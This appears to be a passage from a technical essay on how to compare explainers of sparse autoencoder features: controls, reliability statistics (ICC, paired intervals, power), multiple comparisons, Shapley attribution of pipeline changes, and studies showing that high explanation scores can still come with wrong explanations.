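The author says they are not an expert in interpretability and calls cosine similarity a slightly crude measure. A more basic problem is that similarity to a native explanation doesn't measure accuracy, and neither does agreement with Neuronpedia's labels.

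### The missing controls

Four additions would make the experiment much more informative.

Verbalizers normally sample their text at random, so two native explanations of the same feature will differ. The lift of a second native explanation, written by Qwen's own verbalizer, is a practical ceiling for Gemma's lift. Gemma's 0.209 would be about 70% of that ceiling if it were 0.30, and about a third if it were 0.60.

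A researcher can compare the verbalizer with a nearest-label lookup, which maps a direction into Gemma's space, finds the Gemma SAE feature with the most similar direction, and copies its label. If those labels fit the Qwen features as well as the verbalizer's explanations do, the map accounts for how well the explanations fit, and any labelled dictionary could have replaced the verbalizer. The lookup's labels are shorter than the verbalizer's text, so the comparison should use a detection score or rewrite both in the same format.

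**A shuffled map** is a ridge regression fitted to the same sentences with the pairs scrambled, so that Qwen's activation on one sentence is paired with Gemma's on another. The lift should then drop to about 0. Scrambling also provides a baseline for the cosine of 0.868, which is hard to interpret alone. Averages over whole sentences tend to be alike, so a map can score well by always predicting something close to Gemma's overall average. For vectors of length 1, that constant prediction has an average cosine equal to the length of the overall average. The real map's cosine of 0.868 would mean an FVE of only about 0.05 if that length were 0.85, but 0.74 if it were 0.

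A scorer should use each explanation to predict where the feature is active in Qwen, with hard negatives among the passages. For the food feature, recipes without mushrooms would reveal the narrow explanation's errors. Gemma's verbalizer can also outscore Qwen's on this test, which would be impossible if explanations were scored by their similarity to the one from Qwen's verbalizer.

### Telling map error from explainer error

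When a foreign explanation is wrong, the map may have moved the vector to the wrong place, or the explainer may have described a correctly mapped vector incorrectly. The first is a serious possibility here because Qwen's vectors have 3,584 numbers, and 800 training sentences can't cover every direction in that space. Ridge regression discards any part of a feature's direction that the training sentences don't cover, and it builds the mapped vector entirely from Gemma's activations on those sentences. If the training text closest to a recipe was a passage about mushrooms, the mapped food direction would lean towards mushrooms.

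To separate the two errors, a researcher can build a vector for the feature in Gemma's space without using the map. Both models read the same text. The researcher takes Gemma's average activation on the words where the Qwen feature is active and subtracts its average on the words where the feature is inactive. Gemma's verbalizer then explains this *direct vector* as well as the mapped one, and a scorer grades all the explanations on the Qwen feature. The total loss splits into two parts:

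native − mapped = (native − direct) + (direct − mapped)

Suppose the detection scores are 0.80 for the native explanation, 0.76 for the direct vector and 0.66 for the mapped vector. The map accounts for 0.10 of the total loss of 0.14, and a better map might recover most of it. If the direct vector scored 0.68 instead, the map would account for only 0.02. The remaining 0.12 would come from Gemma's verbalizer or from a difference between the models, since Gemma may have no single direction for what the Qwen feature represents. The direct vector is also imperfect because it includes anything that usually accompanies the feature in the text.

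For a single strange case such as the mushrooms, a few checks can narrow down the cause.

| Check | Expected if the map is at fault | Expected if the explainer is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's verbalizer explains the direct vector | Food | Mushrooms |
| Gemma's verbalizer explains a general food feature from Gemma's own SAE | Food | Mushrooms |
| A lookup finds the Gemma features closest to the mapped vector | Mushroom features | General food features |
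| A second map returns the vector to Qwen's space, and Qwen's verbalizer explains it | Mushrooms, or something unrelated | Food |

The last check is most useful when the answer is "food", because both maps must then have preserved the information. An answer of "mushrooms" is less conclusive, since the return map could have caused the error. Gemma's verbalizer should also explain the mapped vector several times, in case only one explanation mentions mushrooms.

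## Measuring whether the difference exceeds the noise

One explainer can outscore another because its explanations are better, or because the features, examples and test passages in that run happened to suit it. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change with such choices. They focused mainly on comparisons between SAEs, but in one experiment they changed only the explainer.

### Changing one part of the pipeline at a time

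The study used SAEs for two subject models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with about 250 features in most experiments. Each experiment changed one part of the pipeline:

- Corpus: the Pile, the web collection C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- Draw: five random sets of ten examples, taken from each feature's 100 strongest passages.
- Explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini, with the same ten examples.
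- Paraphrase: the original explanation or one of three rewordings.

Gemini Flash scored every explanation on simulation, detection, fuzzing and *purity*. For purity, it rated how clearly each passage expresses the concept in the explanation. The score is high if the passages that express the concept activate the feature more strongly than the rest.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures whether features keep their scores when the pipeline changes:

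ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much a feature's score varies across conditions. Suppose the standard deviation within features is 0.05. If the features' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, the ICC is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.80. If the features are nearly alike, with true scores that have a standard deviation of 0.02, the same noise gives an ICC of only 0.14. By convention, an ICC below 0.5 is poor and one above 0.75 is good.

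Each cell gives the ICC for Pythia, then for Apertus.

| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.028, 0.155 | 0.151, 0.414 | 0.076, 0.018 | 0.122, 0.110 |
| Draw | −0.021, −0.049 | 0.178, 0.071 | 0.349, 0.162 | −0.010, −0.078 |
| Explainer | 0.568, 0.435 | 0.747, 0.846 | 0.295, 0.129 | 0.480, 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860, 0.930 | 0.824, 0.926 | 0.240, 0.267 | 0.650, 0.849 |

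Most scores change far more with a different corpus or sample than with a different explainer. Low agreement between corpora is partly legitimate, since a feature may really behave differently in code and in prose. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, which are both mostly general web text.

### What the explainer row shows

The two explainers' average scores are close together. Standard deviations across features are in brackets.

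| Metric | Pythia, Gemini Flash | Pythia, GPT-4o-mini | Apertus, Gemini Flash | Apertus, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0.740 (0.187) | 0.753 (0.174) | 0.672 (0.225) | 0.709 (0.201) |
| Detection | 0.643 (0.058) | 0.637 (0.047) | 0.617 (0.052) | 0.623 (0.053) |
| Fuzzing | 0.555 (0.055) | 0.550 (0.051) | 0.520 (0.040) | 0.525 (0.044) |
| Purity | 0.621 (0.106) | 0.615 (0.098) | 0.564 (0.122) | 0.589 (0.108) |

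The detection ICCs of 0.747 and 0.846 mean that features with high scores under one explainer tend to have high scores under the other. An ICC doesn't measure which explainer is better. The fuzzing ICCs are low, but the average fuzzing scores are barely above chance and the scores hardly differ between features, so a little noise is enough to reorder the features. The low ICCs may reflect a set of test items on which almost no explanation did well, though the paper treats them as evidence that the metric is unreliable.

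The row also depends on only two explainers, one of which did the scoring. According to *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine*, the usual thresholds assume at least 30 varied targets and three raters, and readers should judge reliability by the confidence interval. For fuzzing on Pythia, the interval runs from −0.133 to 0.647, which spans no agreement to moderate agreement.

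None of the experiments ran the same explainer twice on the same examples, so the row includes any variation between an explainer's attempts. The active passages used for detection are each feature's ten strongest, which both explainers also saw, although the paper describes its test passages as held out.

### Why the draws disagree so much

The simulation values for draws can be near zero even when the explainer writes similar explanations each time. For one Pythia feature, all five draws produced almost the same description, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the test passages. Checking that explanations are similar therefore doesn't show that their scores are similar.

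The prompt may be part of the reason the correlations are unstable. The paper describes simulation as a prediction for every token, but its published prompt specifies one number per passage. If the runs followed that prompt, each correlation was calculated from a small set of numbers, which would be enough to make it unstable.

The average simulation score across all Pythia features was 0.522 in one draw and −0.124 in another. The same two draws produced the highest and lowest averages for Apertus, 0.459 and −0.128. If each feature's examples had varied independently, averages over so many features would have differed by only a few hundredths. Something common to each draw probably moved all the scores together, perhaps a random seed that also fixed the test passages or their order.

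Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, show that the version of the ICC used for the draws is misleading when a condition shifts all scores together. With k conditions, it estimates

(F − C/k) / (F + C + V − C/k)

where F is the variance between features, C the variance of the shifts and V the remaining noise. The shifts can make the result negative even when F is above zero. They recommend also reporting a *consistency* version, F / (F + V), which ignores the shifts. The published averages and standard deviations for Pythia imply that F is about 0.009, C about 0.057 and V about 0.064, so the consistency value would be roughly 0.12 instead of −0.02. For Apertus it would be about 0.04. Features still don't keep their ranks, so the paper's conclusion holds, but a large part of the instability is a shift that would cancel if both explainers were scored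 in the same draw. If someone scored explainer A in one draw and explainer B in another, two equally good explainers could appear to differ by 0.6.

### Overlap among the best features

Researchers often use scores to pick out a few well-explained features, so van der Ben and colleagues also compared the lists of top-scoring features. *Top-k overlap* is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For lists of k features chosen at random from N, they approximate the expected overlap as k / (2N − k). The *lift* is the observed overlap divided by this expected overlap.

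With N = 250 and k = 10, the overlap expected by chance is 10/490, or about 0.02. Two lists of 10 that share one feature have an overlap of 1/19, or 0.053, which is 2.6 times chance (a lift of 2.6). For simulation, the lift between draws was 0.82 on Pythia and 0.97 on Apertus, no better than chance. The lift between paraphrases was 28 on Pythia and 44 on Apertus.

On Pythia, the explainers' top ten features by detection score had only one feature in common, a lift of 2.56, despite an ICC of 0.747. Ties probably explain much of this. Detection used ten active and ten inactive passages with yes-or-no answers, so scores move in steps of 0.05, about as large as the standard deviation across features. Many features must have had the same score, and the way the software broke ties may have determined which of them reached the top ten.

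### Variance components

The paper's third measure divides the variation among its possible causes. A *variance components* model treats each score as a sum:

score = overall average + feature + corpus + draw + explainer + architecture

Each term after the average is a random deviation, and fitting the model estimates how much each kind varies. The published results also include a component for paraphrasing. The table gives percentages for Pythia first, then Apertus.

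| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38, 39 | 60, 46 | 48, 29 | 24, 23 |
| Draw | 50, 47 | 20, 17 | 11, 8 | 63, 62 |
| Explainer | 5, 5 | 11, 9 | 11, 6 | 7, 9 |
| Paraphrase | 4, 5 | 8, 13 | 29, 57 | 7, 5 |
| SAE architecture | 2, 3 | 1, 15 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, and those in the main text differ somewhat, such as 59% for draws on Pythia simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues call the figures approximate because they did not run every combination of conditions. Each column adds up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, so the explainer's 5% is a share of only the variation that the pipeline and the architecture produced.

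The researchers deliberately picked two explainers of similar ability, and a much weaker one would have increased the explainer's share, so the small shares don't show that the choice of explainer is unimportant. The table does give reason for caution when comparing published averages from different studies. If study A reports 0.70 for one explainer and study B reports 0.67 for another, differences in their corpora and draws could easily account for the gap.

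### Paired differences

Scoring both explainers on the same features removes much of this noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the method for comparing language models on a shared set of questions, and it works the same way with features in place of questions. For each feature i, subtract B's score from A's:

dᵢ = aᵢ − bᵢ

The 95% interval for the average difference over n features is then

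d̄ ± 1.96 × s / √n

where d̄ is the average of the differences and s is their standard deviation. Suppose A leads by an average of 0.03 on 200 features and s is 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√200 = 0.014, and the interval is about 0.002 to 0.058. It just excludes zero.

Pairing improves precision because some features are hard or easy for both explainers. If each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, an analysis of the same data that ignored the pairing would have a standard error of √(2 × 0.25² / 200) = 0.025. Its interval would run from −0.019 to 0.079, so the lead would no longer be distinguishable from zero.

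Van der Ben and colleagues don't report paired intervals, but their results allow a rough estimate. If r is the correlation between the explainers' scores, then

s² = s_A² + s_B² − 2 r s_A s_B

and the ICC is close to r when the explainers have similar averages and spreads. For simulation on Apertus, this gives s ≈ 0.23. With 177 features, the number that the paper's overlap figures imply, GPT-4o-mini's lead of 0.037 has an interval of about 0.004 to 0.070. That is probably a real difference on these test items, though not necessarily one of insight. GPT-4o-mini tended to write longer explanations, and limiting both explainers to ten words lowered simulation scores on Apertus.

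In the detection results, Gemini Flash leads by 0.006 on Pythia (interval about 0.001 to 0.011), and GPT-4o-mini leads by 0.006 on Apertus (interval about 0.002 to 0.010). Both leads are distinguishable from zero, but they favor different explainers. A researcher who had tested only one subject model could have reported a statistically significant winner that results on the other would contradict.

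### Repeating whatever the claim should cover

An interval over features measures only how much the average difference would change with other features from the same SAE, given the same prompt, corpus, draw and scorer. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) makes a similar distinction for tests of language models. Someone interested only in a fixed set of questions needs to measure only the randomness in the answers, while someone making a claim about general ability must also allow for the choice of questions.

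Suppose the researcher with the lead of 0.03 repeats the comparison with five wordings of the explainer's prompt and gets leads of 0.05, 0.01, 0.04, −0.01 and 0.06. The average is still 0.03. The standard deviation is 0.029, so the standard error is 0.029/√5 = 0.013. With only five values, the multiplier is 2.78 instead of 1.96, and the interval is about −0.006 to 0.066.

That interval includes zero, while the interval for 200 features did not. Both can be correct. With the original wording, A probably does better than B on features like these. But a claim that A is the better explainer should also hold for reasonable prompts that nobody has tried, and five wordings are too few to establish that. Adding features to the original run can't fix this, because that run used only one wording.

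If all five wordings used the same 200 features, the interval over wordings in turn leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of features. With F features and W wordings, the average difference has a variance of about

σ_F²/F + σ_W²/W + σ_E²/(F × W)

The three terms reflect variation in A's lead between features (σ_F), variation between wordings, some of which favour one explainer (σ_W), and the remaining variation (σ_E). In this example, plausible values are σ_F = 0.12, σ_W = 0.027 and σ_E = 0.16.

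| Features | Wordings | Explanations per explainer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.016 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.011 |

Using four times as many prompt wordings helps more than using ten times as many features, and costs less than half as much. The same reasoning applies to corpora, draws, scorers and subject models, and which of these to sample more heavily depends on the claim. A team that will always use one prompt on one SAE can ignore the variation between prompts. A claim about explainers in general needs several subject models, and two are hardly enough to estimate how much one explainer's lead varies among them.

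Van der Ben and colleagues did not vary the scorer. *C²R* (2026), a study of SAE training, rescored its explanations with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini and found correlations of 0.81 to 0.94. However, both scorers come from the same model family, so they could be biased toward the same explainer.

Repeated runs on one feature are not independent evidence about other features. Five draws for each of 200 features give 1,000 differences. If these have a standard deviation of 0.12 between features and 0.16 within them, treating them as 1,000 separate features would give a standard error of 0.006 instead of the correct 0.010. The simplest remedy is to average the draws for each feature and analyse the 200 averages. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles paraphrases of test questions similarly, resampling each question together with all its paraphrases.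 It also cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Features can come in groups, like the 101 that shared the label "plural nouns" in McCann's data. An explainer that describes one of them badly will probably describe the others badly too, so the analysis should resample the whole group together. With three or more explainers, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends paired analysis to a mixed-effects model with terms for the explainers and for groups of related items. With two explainers and no groups, the simpler repeated-measures test that the paper starts from is equivalent to the paired test.

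### How many features to test

A researcher should choose the number of features before running the comparison. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ at the usual 5% level, the number needed is about

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × s / δ)²

Detecting a difference of 0.03 when the standard deviation is 0.20 takes n = (2.8 × 0.20 / 0.03)² ≈ 350 features. The 200 features in the example give only a 56% chance of detecting it, so a failure to find a difference would have been weak evidence that none exists. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take about 3,100 features, nine times as many as for 0.03. The standard deviation varies with the explainers and the metric, so a small pilot is the best way to estimate it. The library *evalci* (2026) does this kind of calculation for model comparisons, including cases where the same items are hard for both models.

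Using more test passages per feature can reduce the number of features needed. If an explanation leads to the right answer on 80% of passages, its balanced accuracy has a standard error of 0.09 with ten active and ten inactive passages, and 0.04 with 50 of each. If the two explainers' errors are independent, this change reduces s from 0.20 to about 0.165 and the required number of features from 350 to about 240. The reduction will usually be smaller, because both explanations are tested on the same passages and tend to fail on the same ones.

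### Dropped features

A pipeline may return nothing for some features, because it found too few examples or because the explainer reported no clear pattern. Suppose explainer A explains all 200 features and its scores average 0.74, while explainer B explains only 160 and averages 0.77. B appears to lead by 0.03 only because it skipped 40 hard features, on which A averaged 0.58. On the 160 features that both explained, A averaged 0.78, which is 0.01 higher than B.

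Comparing only the shared features gives A a lead of 0.01, but this covers only features that B can explain. For someone who needs a label for every feature, B's failures should count. Giving each failure a chance score of 0.5 lowers B's average to 0.716 and increases A's lead to 0.024. Reporting both comparisons shows how much the ranking depends on how failures are scored. An explainer that reports finding no pattern may still be preferable to one that describes a pattern that isn't there.

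In their corpus experiment, van der Ben and colleagues compared only the 190 of 258 Pythia features that were active in all four corpora. They therefore could not measure the instability of features that are active only in code or only in encyclopedias.

### Choosing the best of several attempts

Some explainers, such as SelfIE, make several attempts to explain each feature. If researchers keep the attempt that scores highest on the test passages, the reported score rises even when every attempt is equally good, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by chance.

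If errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.09, the best score from two attempts is too high by 0.05 on average, and the best from five by 0.10, more than three times the lead of 0.03 in the example. Testing more features won't remove this error, since it has the same sign for every feature. Similarly worded attempts will have similar errors, which reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it.

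The solution is to divide each feature's passages into two sets, using one to choose an attempt and the other to score it. Making several attempts then raises an explainer's score only if the selected explanation really is better. The same rule applies to choosing an insertion strength or a layer.

### Many comparisons

Five explainers form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on four metrics takes 40 comparisons. Even if no explainer were better than another, about two of the differences would be significant at the 5% level. *evalci* therefore corrects for every comparison the researcher ran, including those left out of the write-up. It offers *Holm's procedure*, which limits the chance of even one false result, and the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant.

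Suppose four comparisons have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200. Holm's procedure compares them in order with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first failure. It keeps the first two differences and stops at the third, because 0.030 exceeds 0.025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure uses thresholds of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, and keeps every result up to the largest p-value that meets its threshold, so it keeps three differences. Holm's procedure suits a claim that one explainer beats another, while Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for differences to investigate further. A researcher with one main question can avoid most of the multiple-comparisons problem by naming the main comparison and metric in advance.

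### The stability check and what to report

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *Stability Check* to run before interpreting scores:

1. Choose one part of the pipeline, by default the draw of examples, and repeat the evaluation several times while changing only that part.
2. Calculate the ICC. A value below 0.5 means that the metric's scores are unreliable across the runs.
3. Calculate the lift for the top-scoring features. A value below 2 means that the list of best features is unlikely to recur.

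The check takes fairly little compute and time. Five draws for the Pythia features took 5,970 calls to a language model and about six hours. The threshold for lift is lenient, though, since one shared feature in the top ten is enough to pass when there are 250 features.

A check for comparing explainers also needs to calculate the difference between them in every run. Suppose A's average simulation scores in five draws are 0.21, 0.30, 0.55, 0.11 and −0.09, and B's are 0.18, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each explainer's scores vary by more than 0.6 and could fail the check, but A leads by 0.03 every time. A metric can also pass the check without consistently favoring one explainer. Detection passes both thresholds on Pythia and on Apertus when the explainer changes, but the higher-scoring explainer differs between the two subject models.

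The paper's reporting checklist needs similar additions, because it was designed for studies of SAEs.

| Item | Required by the checklist | To add when comparing explainers |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Name, size and subject matter | Features that each pipeline lost, and the score with failures counted |
| Examples | Number and method of selection | Whether the explainers saw the same ones, and whether any reappear in the test |
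| Draws | Number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation | The difference between explainers in each draw |
| Explainer | Model and version | Prompt, number of attempts and rule for choosing among them |
| Stability | ICC, top-k lift or both | Average paired difference, its interval, and what varied between runs |
| Scorer | No entry | Model and version, and whether it is related to an explainer |
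| Test items | No entry | Number per feature, and the score of the best explanation-free rule |
| Comparisons | No entry | How many the researcher ran, and which was the main one |

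## Working out what caused a difference and what it means

Suppose two pipelines have explained the same features. With the same scorer and test passages, the old pipeline averages 0.70 on detection and the new one 0.80, and the gap remains after all the controls. The new pipeline uses a different explainer, prompt and method of choosing examples. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could have caused the gap.

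### Swapping one component at a time

The direct way to find what caused a difference in scores between two pipelines is to put one part of the new pipeline into the old one and score the result. Swaps like this explain one particular gap, whereas variance components estimate how much a kind of choice matters across many pipelines. Testing every combination of three parts with two versions each takes eight runs, including the original two.

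| Components from the new pipeline | Detection score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Prompt | 0.71 |
| Examples | 0.72 |
| Explainer | 0.73 |
| Prompt and examples | 0.73 |
| Explainer and examples | 0.75 |
| Explainer and prompt | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Swapping the prompt adds 0.01 if done first and 0.05, half the gap, if done last. The new prompt does little for the old explainer, perhaps because the weaker model can't make the distinctions the prompt requires. The examples add 0.02 whatever the order.

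Averaging over all the possible orders removes this dependence:

share of a component = average over orders of (score just after swapping it − score just before)

Three components can be changed in six different orders. The prompt adds 0.01 in the three orders where it comes before the explainer and 0.05 in the three where it comes after, so its share is the average, 0.03. The explainer's share is 0.05 and the examples' is 0.02, and the three shares add up to the gap of 0.10. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a joint payoff among players.

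However, no single swap of the prompt in the table adds 0.03. The new prompt adds 0.01 with the old explainer and examples, and 0.05 when the rest of the pipeline is already new. The average divides the gap fairly but is a poor guide to which component to change, so a report should also include the gain from swapping each component first and the gain from swapping it last.

Testing every combination of old and new components takes 32 runs for five components, and each additional component doubles that number. An alternative that needs fewer runs is to put each new component into the old pipeline on its own, then put each old component back into the new pipeline on its own. For five components, this takes 12 runs, including one for each original pipeline. If components interact only in pairs, the average of a component's effects in the two pipelines equals its Shapley value.

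Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a simple difference. The prompt helps the new explainer by 0.04 more than it helps the old one, but that figure combines four averages instead of two. If the runs have equal and independent errors, the interaction's standard error is √2 times that of a simple difference. Calculating the interaction separately for each feature and using a paired interval across features will usually reduce the standard error.

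The scorer and test items have to stay the same throughout. If two published pipelines also differ in scoring, the first step is to rescore both sets of explanations the same way. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* separates four parts of scoring that could differ: the metric, the source of the labels that mark where a concept occurs, whether those labels apply to passages or single tokens, and the dataset.

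*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments close to this design, in which one part of a prompted pipeline was changed at a time for 1,000 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The scores measure *clarity*, or how well texts written from an explanation activate the feature.

| Change | Clarity |
|---|---|
| Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Explainer: GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o | 0.58 → 0.61 |
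| Sample explanations in the prompt: 0 to 20 | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| Activating passages: 5 to 50 | 0.56 → 0.60 |
| Highlighting: marked tokens to activation values | 0.57 → 0.59 |

The standard pipeline apparently used GPT-4o mini with two sample explanations. Giving GPT-4o mini twenty raised clarity to 0.61, the same as replacing it with GPT-4o. A study that compared GPT-4o mini given twenty samples with GPT-4o given two would therefore have found no difference in clarity. Puri and colleagues did not try GPT-4o with twenty samples, so their results can't show whether the two gains add together.

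### High scores with wrong explanations

Finding the cause of a gain doesn't show that the better explanations are right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4's explanations of 300 GPT-2 XL neurons. These explanations all had simulation scores of at least 0.8, in the top 0.6%. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and wrote a sentence containing each. The team also collected text on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered the active words.

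The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. Their average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for explanations paired with random neurons, so they were informative but unreliable. For example, one neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week was active on *Wednesday* in one test sentence but not on *Thursday* in another.

Among these neurons, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score. This may be partly because scores between 0.8 and 1 leave little variation to correlate with. The original test also used only ten excerpts per neuron, five of them random, so it would rarely detect an over-broad explanation.

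Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the output in the way their explanations suggest. If some neurons represent the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving them the values they had in "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, the team picked the neurons with the best-scoring explanations for that concept and replaced their values together. On most tasks this worked about as often as replacing the same number of random neurons, though neurons for numbers did better.

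Choosing neurons by how closely their activity followed the concept worked far better in every task. That method had the advantage of using activations from the test inputs, but its success means that there were influential neurons the explanations did not identify. The finding applies to neurons in one old model. Huang and colleagues suspect that single neurons are the wrong unit to explain, and they found no task in which changing one neuron changed the behaviour.

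### A bad description or a bad feature

When a score is low, the explainer may have described the feature badly, or the feature may have no short description. Puri and colleagues designed their measures to tell these cases apart. For clarity, a language model writes texts that fit the explanation, and the subject model processes them alongside random passages. The AUC for separating the two sets by activation then gives

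clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

A value of 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. *Responsiveness* applies the same formula to real passages, which a language model has rated as clearly expressing the concept or not. *Purity* is the average precision on those passages. To calculate it, a researcher ranks the passages by activation, finds the precision at each passage that fits the explanation, and averages the results. If the only two fitting passages rank first and third, purity is ½ × (1/1 + 2/3) = 0.83. If they rank third and fourth, it is ½ × (1/3 + 2/4) = 0.42.

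| Pattern | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | "Belt", for a feature active on "under someone's belt" | The description is close but imprecise |
| Low purity, although the description fits the main concept | A feature that also responds to unrelated things | The feature is polysemantic |
| Low responsiveness and purity | A description that covers far more than the feature does | The description is too broad |

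In the first row, texts about leather belts don't activate the feature, but the real passages that activate it contain the word *belt*. A better explainer can fix this mismatch. Low purity is harder to interpret, because Puri and colleagues would accept a description that lists several unrelated meanings. If two explainers' descriptions of a feature both have low purity, a researcher can join them and measure purity again. Higher purity would mean each explainer had found part of what the feature responds to.

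These measures also change some comparisons. Gemma 2 2B's neurons had higher average clarity than its SAE features (0.67 against 0.57) but lower purity (0.61 against 0.69). The SAE features were less mixed but needed more exact wording. In a separate test on Llama, the 10% of neurons with the highest simulation scores had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than average, and worse purity. Ranking explanations by simulation would have favoured some that covered only one of a neuron's meanings.

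### Features from untrained networks

Even a correct explanation may describe something that the subject model never learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They used Llama 3.1 70B to explain 100 features from each SAE and to score the explanations.

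The fuzzing results for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped. The scores still had some meaning, since a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared scored near chance. A network with random weights still gives the same word a similar vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature for it. One such feature was active on the word *small*, which is easy to explain and test.

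A simple measure of complexity did separate the models. It is the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is token t's share of the feature's total activation in its strongest examples. A feature active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models but tended to stay low in the random ones. Some features of the trained model had both high entropy and a high fuzzing score.

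Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned features. They mention an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which explanation scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was wider for smaller models.

Two explainers can still be compared on the same features despite the overlap, because the better one may well describe *small* more accurately. But the overlap limits what the winner's score means, since predicting a feature's activity is different from revealing something the subject learned. It may also hide differences between explainers. If most sampled features respond to a single word, a weak explainer can score about as well as a strong one, so it helps to report the gap separately for low-entropy and high-entropy features.

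### What a feature does to the output

Most explanation scores concern what activates a feature. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* defines the goal this way and excludes effects on the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give an example of what this misses. One feature is active on sentences about business competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would convey alone.

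One study compared ordinary prompted explanations with two methods that start from the subject model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the subject model uses to turn its final vector into token scores, then gives the explainer the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The second amplifies the feature while the subject model processes a few random prompts, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions in both cases.

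The input test was the one described earlier for *SAEExplainer*, with five texts that should activate the feature and five that should not. For the output test, the team amplified the feature in one set of generated texts and two random features in two other sets. A judging model then had to pick the set that matched the explanation, and a random guess would be right one time in three.

Explanations from activating passages did better on the input test, and those from output tokens did better on the output test, often by large margins. The pattern held even for neuron explanations that an earlier pipeline had selected for high simulation scores, which led on the input test but not on the output test. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the output test as fairly noisy, but FADE has a similar result from a different test.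 Its *faithfulness* measure is

(R_max − R₀) / (1 − R₀)

where R₀ is the share of generated texts that express the concept when the feature is switched off, and R_max is the highest share at any strength. If the share rises from 10% to 28%, faithfulness is 0.18/0.90 = 0.20. Descriptions based on output tokens averaged 0.29, compared with 0.21 for those based on passages, but their clarity was only 0.38 against 0.57.

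Output-based descriptions can also cover features that a prompted explainer has to skip. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features with no known activating text and used their output tokens to write candidate prompts. These prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, but only 9% of those from feed-forward layers. Both kinds of description are therefore useful, and a higher score on input tests is not enough to show that an explainer is better for choosing features to steer with.

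### An agent, a pipeline and human experts

A careful explainer may score lower than a careless one if the score ignores part of what makes an explanation good. That is one way to read a 2026 study in which Parkhamchuk and Payne compared three sources of explanations for 27 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The first was EleutherAI's Delphi, used as an ordinary prompted pipeline. The second was an agent that could write test sentences, amplify the feature, score its own drafts and revise them. The third was a group of interpretability researchers, who used Neuronpedia and could also test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the explanations for the first two sources and scored those from all three.

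| Measure | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

The post's summary makes the gap look wider than this by comparing the experts' 58% on detection with the other two sources' averages over all three scores.

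Perhaps the experts wrote worse explanations. They followed five criteria set for the study, which included covering edge cases and mentioning effects on the output, and nobody independent judged the explanations. An explanation that a capable reader can't apply is also a poor label, even if an expert wrote it. One expert explanation, about grammatical words in nonstandard uses, scored 30.5% on detection. An uninformative explanation would score around 50%, so this one must have misled the scorer, although the post reports that it held up in manual tests.

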